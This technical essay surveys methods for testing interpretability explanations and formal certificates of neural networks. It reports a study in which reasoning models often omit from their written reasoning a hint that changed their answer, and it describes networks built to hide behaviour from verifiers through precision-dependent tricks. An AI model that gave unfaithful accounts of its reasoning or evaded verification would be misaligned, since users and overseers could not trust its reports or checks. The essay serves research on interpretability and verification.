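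The procedure works backwards from the network's output and, in a single run, makes every replacement the explanation permits. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. The group first tested the procedure on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, using a scale where 100% was the original performance and 0% was performance with shuffled labels. Two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84%. The full explanation, which made more specific claims and so permitted more replacements, recovered 72%.

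The second test concerned induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after text of the form "AB ... A". The simplest explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the performance. That figure rose to 86% after the researchers let information flow through more paths, for instance by allowing the model to compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one.

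A high score doesn't prove an explanation right. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't show which of them a component detects. An explanation can also score too high if it omits a component that works against the behaviour, because scrambling that component may improve performance. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to an explanation where it would change the score most, which is a search for a counter-explanation.

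Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later described the work's main contribution as negative results about interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. The group abandoned this line of research within months. Another commenter replied that the method had been useful on toy models, where an explanation of modular arithmetic held up quite well.

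### Six circuits under statistical tests

Causal scrubbing produces a score but no standard for passing. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set standards for three properties that an ideal circuit should have:

- Equivalence: on random examples of the task, the circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse.
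- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. To judge a connection, the researchers compared the effect of removing it with the effect of removing connections from random paths that they had added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known in advance. The other four came from trained models:

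| Task | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Compute the share of one token | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Complete Python documentation | small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Name the recipient ("Mary") | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
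| Give a later year | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The failures are more informative than the passes, because passing the first two tests means only that the data did not contradict equivalence or independence. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that did much better than the model on half of the examples and much worse on the rest would pass.

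The two failed GPT-2 circuits were still more faithful to the model than random circuits with 90% of the full model's size. But the researchers could remove about half of the connections from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the recipient circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The failed independence tests show that the rest of the network also contained information relevant to the task that the circuits left out.

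Researchers often argue for a circuit by showing that the model does badly without it, but this is weak evidence on its own because the harm can be an artefact of the values that replace the circuit. For all four trained circuits, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. But for both GPT-2 tasks, removing the entire model did less harm than removing the proposed circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from a similar prompt with key words exchanged, but not when they were all zero.

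### Many circuits can pass the same test

When one circuit passes, other circuits may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted these alternatives in networks small enough for a program to list the candidates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

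The researchers first listed every possible circuit and ran each one without the rest of the network. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. A neuron that adds the two inputs, for example, has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. If values of 1 or more count as "true", the neuron computes OR, but if only 2 counts as "true", it computes AND. Later layers rule out some of these readings. Even so, the perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

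A second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for its steps inside the network. The researchers swapped values in the algorithm and the corresponding values in the network, then checked whether both gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithm and network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several gates at once lowered these numbers, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates.

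The researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Listing every circuit in a network of this size is impossible, so they examined only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

The counts overstate the number of serious rival explanations, because a circuit with one superfluous connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. But two different algorithms that both pass are enough to show that passing doesn't rule out other explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from these toy networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

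How much this matters depends on what the explanation is meant to establish. In the small model, {3} and {1,2} are both minimal sufficient sets for (1,1,1). They do not conflict, because one set being sufficient does not rule out another. Two circuits can be compatible in the same way, but they conflict once someone presents one of them as the way the network really computes its answer. A researcher who only wants to predict or control the model may be content with either.

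### Proofs that use an explanation

These tests all check a limited set of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations to prove how accurate a model is over every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters.

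The explanation is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. To turn this into a proof, the researchers assumed that whatever the explanation left out took its most harmful values, as in the last row of the ablation table above. A poor explanation then gives a low bound on accuracy, but the bound is still valid.

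Here are three of the 102 proof strategies, with averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | What it uses | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing about the model's internals | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | the division into attention, copying and a direct path | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | the whole explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The cubic proof uses simpler versions of each input sequence that keep its largest number, its last number and at most one other number. If one of these transformers is right on all the simpler versions, it is also right on the original. The proof therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four and assumes the worst-case order for the sequence. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

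Shorter proofs give weaker bounds because they have to allow for small errors accumulating. The network's attention scores come from a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, which would be a serious obstacle for networks with many layers.

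At this size, running the model on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy, so the proofs are mainly useful for grading the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for explanations from any source because it assesses accuracy and simplicity together. There is some evidence that more faithful explanations get higher grades. Among proofs that reduced attention to a single pattern, the bounds were generally higher for models whose attention was closer to a single pattern. A high bound doesn't make the explanation unique, since the theorem only bounds the model's accuracy and another explanation might support an equally good proof.

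### Circuits with a guarantee

A proof can also be about the circuit itself. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural-network verifier to find circuits that stay close to the full model throughout a region of inputs. They place a copy of the network beside the original, set everything outside the proposed circuit to zero in the copy, and give both the same input. The verifier then has to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance:

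$$\forall x \in D:\quad |f_C(x) - f(x)| \leq \delta.$$

Here $f_C$ is the circuit's output and $\delta$ is the tolerance. For classifiers, the output is the score of the correct class. The domain $D$ consists of small boxes around three images. The program starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal that the verifier can certify.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with a simple test on the three images in place of the verifier. They then checked whether the resulting circuits also met the tolerance everywhere in the boxes:

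| Images | Components | Radius | Circuit size, simple test | Circuit size, verified | Simple-test circuits that held | Mean time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

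TaxiNet contains runway images for steering aircraft on the ground. On all four datasets, the verified circuits held in every case and had only slightly more components, but obtaining the guarantee took a lot of time.

The comparison favors the verifier because the simple test checks only the three images, not other points in the boxes. A test that also sampled those points would probably have caught some of the failures. The paper's claim that even infinitesimal changes break the simpler circuits is also too strong, since 46% of those on MNIST still held at a radius of 0.005. The result also depends on the criterion, as 73% of the simple-test circuits on MNIST held when they only had to keep the correct class ahead of its closest rival by half the original margin.

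Replacing the components outside a circuit with zero is an arbitrary choice, so Hadad and colleagues add a second guarantee, which covers every set of values those components can take when the network processes inputs from a given region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average replacements met this standard, depending on the dataset. Average times for the verified searches ranged from 3 to 90 minutes. On CIFAR-10 the certified circuits excluded few filters, keeping 65.6 of the 72.

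Circuits lack a convenient property of sufficient sets, because adding a component can break a circuit that worked. The paper's example has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and six components, whose outputs the network combines with XOR:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ |
| $v_6$ | 0 |

The whole network outputs $x_2$, and so does $v_1$ alone. Adding $v_2$ breaks this circuit, and adding $v_3$ as well repairs it. Removing any one component from $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ breaks the circuit, so a program that removes one component at a time could stop there, even though removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together would leave a working circuit.

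Adding components can't break a circuit if the guarantee covers both kinds of variation, the replacement values come from a region at least as large as the input region, and values from different inputs can always occur together. The last condition is demanding, since components that respond to the same input tend to vary together. When all three conditions hold, one pass of deletion gives a minimal circuit. A duality theorem also links circuits to blocking sets, which are sets of components whose ablation makes the full model unfaithful. A smallest set containing at least one component from every blocking set is a smallest circuit. On 50 MNIST images, the researchers used blocking sets of up to three components to compute a lower bound on circuit size. Some circuits from the deletion search matched this bound, which proves that they are as small as possible.

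A guarantee for one circuit doesn't rule out other circuits. In the XOR example, $\{v_2, v_4\}$ also outputs $x_2$ on every input and needs both of its components, yet it shares neither with $\{v_1\}$. There are five such minimal circuits in all. Checking every input proves each of them correct but doesn't identify any one of them as the real mechanism.

### Testing the reasons a model gives

Most users of a language model can't look inside it, but they can ask why it gave an answer. The reply is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the answer. Users can still test the reply by changing a factor in the question and asking again.

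Changing a factor that an explanation cites tests whether that factor was necessary, while changing one that it omits tests whether the cited factors were enough. Suppose the small model also output a reason for each answer, and gave "because $x_3$ is 1" for its output of 1 on (1,1,1). Changing $x_3$ leaves the output at 1, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. So $x_3 = 1$ was not necessary, although it was enough for the output. Now suppose the model gave "because $x_3$ is 0" for its output of 0 on (1,0,0). Changing $x_2$, which the explanation doesn't mention, turns the output to 1, so $x_3 = 0$ was not enough.

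In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning omits factors that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged using the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and later models may differ.

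If the hint caused the switch and the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning doesn't fully explain the answer. A single switch is weak evidence that the hint caused it, because a language model may answer the same question differently on two runs. So a tester has to ask the question repeatedly and compare how often the answer changes with and without the hint.

A model that mentions the hint passes only for that hint. It may have relied on something else in the question that nobody varied. The mention also doesn't show how the model used the hint, since the model could have chosen the answer first and written a plausible justification afterwards. Testing this would require altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

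More testing gives evidence only about the kinds of changes the tester tries. If 300 random changes to omitted factors all leave the answer the same, the sampling bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such changes would alter it. The bound applies only to changes drawn in the same way, so varying names and dates gives no evidence about whether reordering the answer options would change the answer.

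## How to check a certificate before relying on it

A correct certificate can still mislead the person who relies on it. The proof may be about a different claim from the one she has in mind, inputs that cannot exist, or a slightly different model from the one that made the decision. The checks below start with the claim and end with the sentence she reads.

### The claim and its definitions

PyXAI is a program that computes formal explanations for models built from decision trees. In 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported that many of its explanations were wrong or not minimal. PyXAI's developers admit one bug in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, but attribute the many other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. The critics treated an explanation as a set of features held at their present values, while PyXAI builds its explanations from conditions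 in the trees, such as "age over 5".

The developers' example is a model that decides whether a patient can have a medicine. It approves anyone over 5 who is either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the two definitions give different answers:

| Question | Sets of features | Conditions from the trees |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes the approval? | {age} | "over 5 and at most 30"; "over 5 and unvaccinated" |
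| What could change it? | {age} | "at most 5"; "over 30 and vaccinated" |

Both columns are correct. Under the first definition, "over 5 and unvaccinated" looks like an error, because an age of 25 is enough by itself. But the first definition also gives {age} as a change set, which leaves out that only an age of 5 or less would work. At 31, for example, the patient would still get the medicine unless she had also been vaccinated.

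When two tools disagree about the same prediction, they may be checking different formulas, so readers should compare the formulas before calling the disagreement a bug. Each formula should also state its domain, including the radius for an image or the distribution for a sampled claim.

### Impossible combinations of features

Many proofs cover every combination of feature values, including ones that no applicant could have. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) examines the effect of using constraints to exclude the impossible combinations.

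Suppose that in the small model $x_2 = 1$ requires $x_3 = 1$, perhaps because a bank opens a savings account ($x_2$) only for people who already have a current account ($x_3$). This excludes (0,1,0) and (1,1,0). On the six remaining inputs, the output always equals $x_3$, which changes the explanation of (1,0,0):

| | All eight inputs | Six possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {2,3} | {3} |
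| Minimal change sets | {2} and {3} | {3} |
| Feature 2 | necessary | irrelevant |

Holding $x_3$ at 0 now also holds $x_2$ at 0, so an explanation can omit feature 2. The old witness for {2} was (1,1,0), an applicant with a savings account but no current account. Advice based on it would have led her to seek something the bank doesn't offer.

If the domain is restricted, a set of features that was sufficient on the full domain stays sufficient, though it may no longer be minimal. Claims that a feature is necessary or irrelevant need a new proof for the smaller domain.

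A feature the model never uses can still become relevant. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the model outputs 1 exactly when $x_1 = 0$ and does not use $x_2$, but every input with $x_1 = 1$ must also have $x_2 = 1$. For the input (0,0), $x_2 = 0$ therefore guarantees that $x_1 = 0$ and that the output is 1, so {2} is a minimal sufficient set alongside {1}.

Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. Suppose a model's output depends only on the last of 21 yes-or-no features, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the others are. If every feature is 1, any ten of the first twenty are sufficient, which gives 184,756 minimal sufficient sets in addition to {21}. Cooper and Amgoud propose comparing the possible inputs that each explanation covers, and discarding an explanation if another covers all the same inputs and more. In this example, that leaves only {21}.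 But finding such explanations is much harder than finding ordinary ones. Working from a sample of inputs makes it easier, but sacrifices a property that keeps the explanations coherent as a whole.

Impossible inputs can also come from the translation into logic. If a solver treats "over 5" and "over 30" as unrelated yes-or-no variables, it can produce a patient who is over 30 but not over 5. PyXAI prevents this with a "domain theory" that links the conditions. According to its developers, two of the wrong change sets in the bug report disappear when the program uses this theory.

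A missing constraint often shows up in the witnesses, so someone who knows the data should read a few of them. Constraints that are too strict are harder to notice. If they contradict each other, no input satisfies them, and every claim that no counterexample exists is trivially true. To test for this, one can drop the requirement that the output differ and run the reasoner again. It should find an input that satisfies the constraints, and the instance itself should satisfy them too.

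### The encoded model and the deployed one

A reasoner works on a translation of the model, which can differ from the program that makes the decisions. The bug that PyXAI's developers admitted was one such difference. When equal numbers of trees in a random forest voted for each class, PyXAI did not apply the tie-break rule correctly, so some of its explanations were wrong. The developers think such cases are infrequent and would be rarer with more trees. Comparing the translation with the program on ordinary inputs could easily miss this error, so a tester should include inputs that produce ties.

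Most neural-network verifiers prove claims about exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. A certificate may therefore not hold for the network as it actually runs. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Results can also change with the order of additions, which can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

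Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verified claim. They chose images very close to the limit of what a verifier called MIPVerify would accept. MIPVerify certified that no permitted change to these images would alter their class, but they found permitted changes that did when the networks ran in PyTorch, a standard software library, on ordinary processors and graphics cards.

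A network's designer can cause far larger discrepancies. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently in different computing environments. One classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics card, scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them detected the second network's hidden behaviour, but none detected the kind that depends on precision.

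How much this matters for a network that nobody has tampered with is a separate question. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast the margin between two classes can change. It certifies an input with margin $m$ for changes up to a distance $\varepsilon$ if, for every rival class,

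$$m > L\,\varepsilon.$$

For example, with $m = 0.5$, $L = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the input passes with 0.05 to spare. A rounding error of 0.0000001 wouldn't change that result, but an error of 0.1 might.

Murray searched for certified test images that the network, running in 32-bit arithmetic, would classify differently after a permitted change. For three normally trained networks, he found none at the usual values of $\varepsilon$. False certificates existed, but at distances of about two millionths or less. He then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude:

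| Images | Certificates refuted after the change | Share of certificates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 of 9,549 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

Altering the MNIST network lowered its accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. The search could have missed some false certificates. Murray's own certifier adds a limit on the rounding error to its certification test and rejects every certificate that the search refuted.

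On this evidence, rounding is a small risk for a network its owner trained normally but a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier. Explanations may be more vulnerable to rounding errors than these experiments suggest, because deletion frees features until the proof fails, which can use up most of the spare margin, and many witnesses lie almost on the decision boundary. A certificate for a neural network should therefore record the precision, software library, hardware and batch size it assumes. Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation can be sound for a deployed network if the environment always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order exactly.

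### Independent checks of the proof

A reader should rerun any witness on the deployed model, not on the solver's translation of it. If the certificate claims that no witness exists, she needs either a proof she can check or an explainer that has been proven correct.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, describe a checker for proofs from Marabou, a widely used verifier. Take a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

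$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = 2h_2 - h_1.$$

The last equation, $2h_2 - h_1 - y = 0$, shows that $y$ can't reach 4. Since $h_2$ is at most 1 and $h_1$ is at least 0, a $y$ of 4 or more would make the left side at most $2 - 0 - 4 = -2$, not 0. In general, such a proof lists a multiplier for each equation such that the weighted sum can't equal zero within the bounds. Here the multiplier is 1 for the last equation and 0 for the others. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

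When the verifier uses branch and bound, each final case needs its own multipliers. The checker must confirm every contradiction and check that the cases together cover every possibility. An earlier checker used floating-point arithmetic, so it was itself subject to rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues built a checker that uses exact arithmetic, and its core has a machine-checked proof that valid multipliers rule out a solution. They have also proven several properties of the surrounding program, but not yet the correctness of the whole checker. Their checker is slower than the earlier one.

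Even a perfect checker of this kind proves a claim about the network in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't detect the deployment problems described above. It also can't check whether someone encoded the right question.

Researchers have proven the explainer itself correct for some models. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) used the proof assistant Coq to verify algorithms for monotonic classifiers, then extracted a working program from the proofs. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) covers listing explanations for the same kind of model.

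These guarantees hold only if the model is monotonic. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The test for monotonic models runs it on (0,0) and (1,1), gets 0 both times and reports that neither feature needs fixing, although (0,1) has output 1. This error occurs even if the program implements the algorithm correctly, because the model isn't monotonic.

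"Formally verified" may also describe only the theory, not the program that applies it. Murray checked his theorems with a proof assistant, but the certifier in his experiments is a separate Python program that he acknowledges he has not verified. Agreement between several verifiers is weaker evidence than a checked proof because they can all miss the same problem, as all eight did with the network that behaved differently at different precisions.

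### Excluded features and their proxies

A proof that a model ignores a feature doesn't show that it ignores the information in that feature. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from district 1 and never asks about ethnicity:

| | Live in district 1 | Live elsewhere | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Group B | 100 | 900 | 10% |

If the domain contains every combination of group and district, the group is irrelevant to every decision, and a certificate can prove it. But someone who knows only an applicant's district can guess her group correctly 90% of the time, so the district acts as a proxy.

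A perfect proxy can show up when the domain contains only combinations of feature values that really occur. If everyone in group A lived in district 1 and everyone in group B lived elsewhere, the group alone would be a sufficient set for each decision. Cooper and Amgoud's example of a feature that the model does not use shows the same effect. An auditor can repeat the relevance test with realistic constraints to see whether an excluded feature reappears.

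The test is fragile, because a single member of group A who lives elsewhere and gets a loan shows that being in group A doesn't guarantee refusal. For ordinary, imperfect proxies, the auditor has to compare refusal rates between groups or measure how well the certificate's features predict the protected feature.

The coverage rule can also hide an explanation that an auditor needs. Suppose everyone in group A lives in district 1, along with a few members of group B. "District 1" then covers more people than "group A", so the rule discards "group A" as an explanation. Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous, which is reasonable for a reader who wants to know what the model computes, but an auditor looking for discrimination should turn the rule off.

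### Explanations chosen from many

A provider can mislead people with a correct explanation. In an example from *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), Bob tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change few features, yet he withholds this one, which changes only one.

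Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to two things: the set of explanations that the provider's models and methods can produce, and a rule for ranking them. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first. The difficulty for an auditor is that the provider can choose the rule after seeing the results. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary contract earns €25,000. Two changes would get her a loan:

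| Change | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €28,000 and be a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| Earn €26,000, have a permanent contract and be 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The first ranks higher if the rule counts changed features, and the second if it uses distance. Both rules are standard, so a provider who wants to hide the role of gender can say that he uses distance.

The researchers also simulated an audit using census data and the DiCE search program. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to rank explanations by the number of changed features. The auditor could rerun everything the provider had disclosed. The first ten cases showed no discrepancies, and the first 100 showed eight. At that rate, an audit of ten random cases would find no discrepancies about 43% of the time, and the auditor would need to check 36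 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Average quality scores are also unreliable. In 25 of 100 comparisons between runs with different random seeds, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. DiCE stops at the first valid answer it finds, so restricting its search sometimes improves the score.

Reproducing an explanation shows that the stated procedure could have produced it, but the provider may have tried other seeds or settings without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that providers disclose their full settings, that policy fix the seeds in advance, and that regulators set common standards for each field.

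Exact methods remove the randomness, but a prediction can still have many minimal sets, and the provider can choose among them. If an auditor can query the model, a simpler defence is to test it herself. She can run it once with only Alice's gender changed to see whether the decision changes, and Bob cannot influence the result.

### From a certificate to a sentence

Most people will read a certificate only after a person or program has put it into words. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) studied this step at J.P. Morgan in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*. Their certificates concern financial workflows, not classifiers. Such a certificate might list the steps by which a process reaches a forbidden state.

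One small neural network writes the explanation, and a second tries to reconstruct the certificate from the text alone. A program then counts the explanation as sound if every reconstructed fact occurs in the original certificate. The system passed this check for 90.0% of 420 certificates, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general-purpose language models.

The comparison favours the small system because it could choose among the outputs of 37 settings, while each pair of language models had one attempt. The small system's pass rate was only 61.7% with its best single setting. The full system's pass rate fell to 82.4% on explanations phrased in ways it hadn't seen in training.

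The 42 failures were of three kinds:

| Error | Explanations |
|---|---|
| A step in the wrong role, such as part of the starting set placed in a later one | 20 |
| Steps left out | 14 |
| The structure of the argument misdescribed | 8 |

In 33 of these, only one fact was wrong. A single error is easy to overlook in a fluent paragraph, and it can invalidate the proof.

The soundness test can also pass a text that leaves out part of a sufficient set. "The output is 0 because $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0" is a correct account of (1,0,0) when all eight inputs are possible. If the writer shortens it to "because $x_3$ is 0", the text can still pass, because the remaining fact is in the certificate. But $x_3 = 0$ is not sufficient, since (1,1,0) also has $x_3 = 0$ and its output is not 0. Rodriguez and colleagues measure completeness separately and let it vary with the type of certificate, but for a sufficient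 set it has to be 100%.

A fixed template that inserts the features and the domain avoids these errors, and templates may be adequate because explanations of classifiers take few forms. The people responsible for the workflows found the generated texts clear and usable, but the researchers have not yet run a formal study of whether readers understand them.

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller raises the more basic objection that a system that recommends one option and then justifies it encourages people to accept or reject the recommendation without thinking the problem through. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which people consider several options and the system gives evidence for and against each. For the small model's instance (1,0,0), the evidence for output 0 is that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0. The evidence for output 1 is that $x_1$ is 1, a fact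 that a sufficient set for the refusal leaves out.

Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). Participants who saw evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than those who received a recommendation. But they were also slightly more likely to go against the model when it was right. The study used statistical weights as evidence, not proofs, so it doesn't show whether certificates would help people in the same way.
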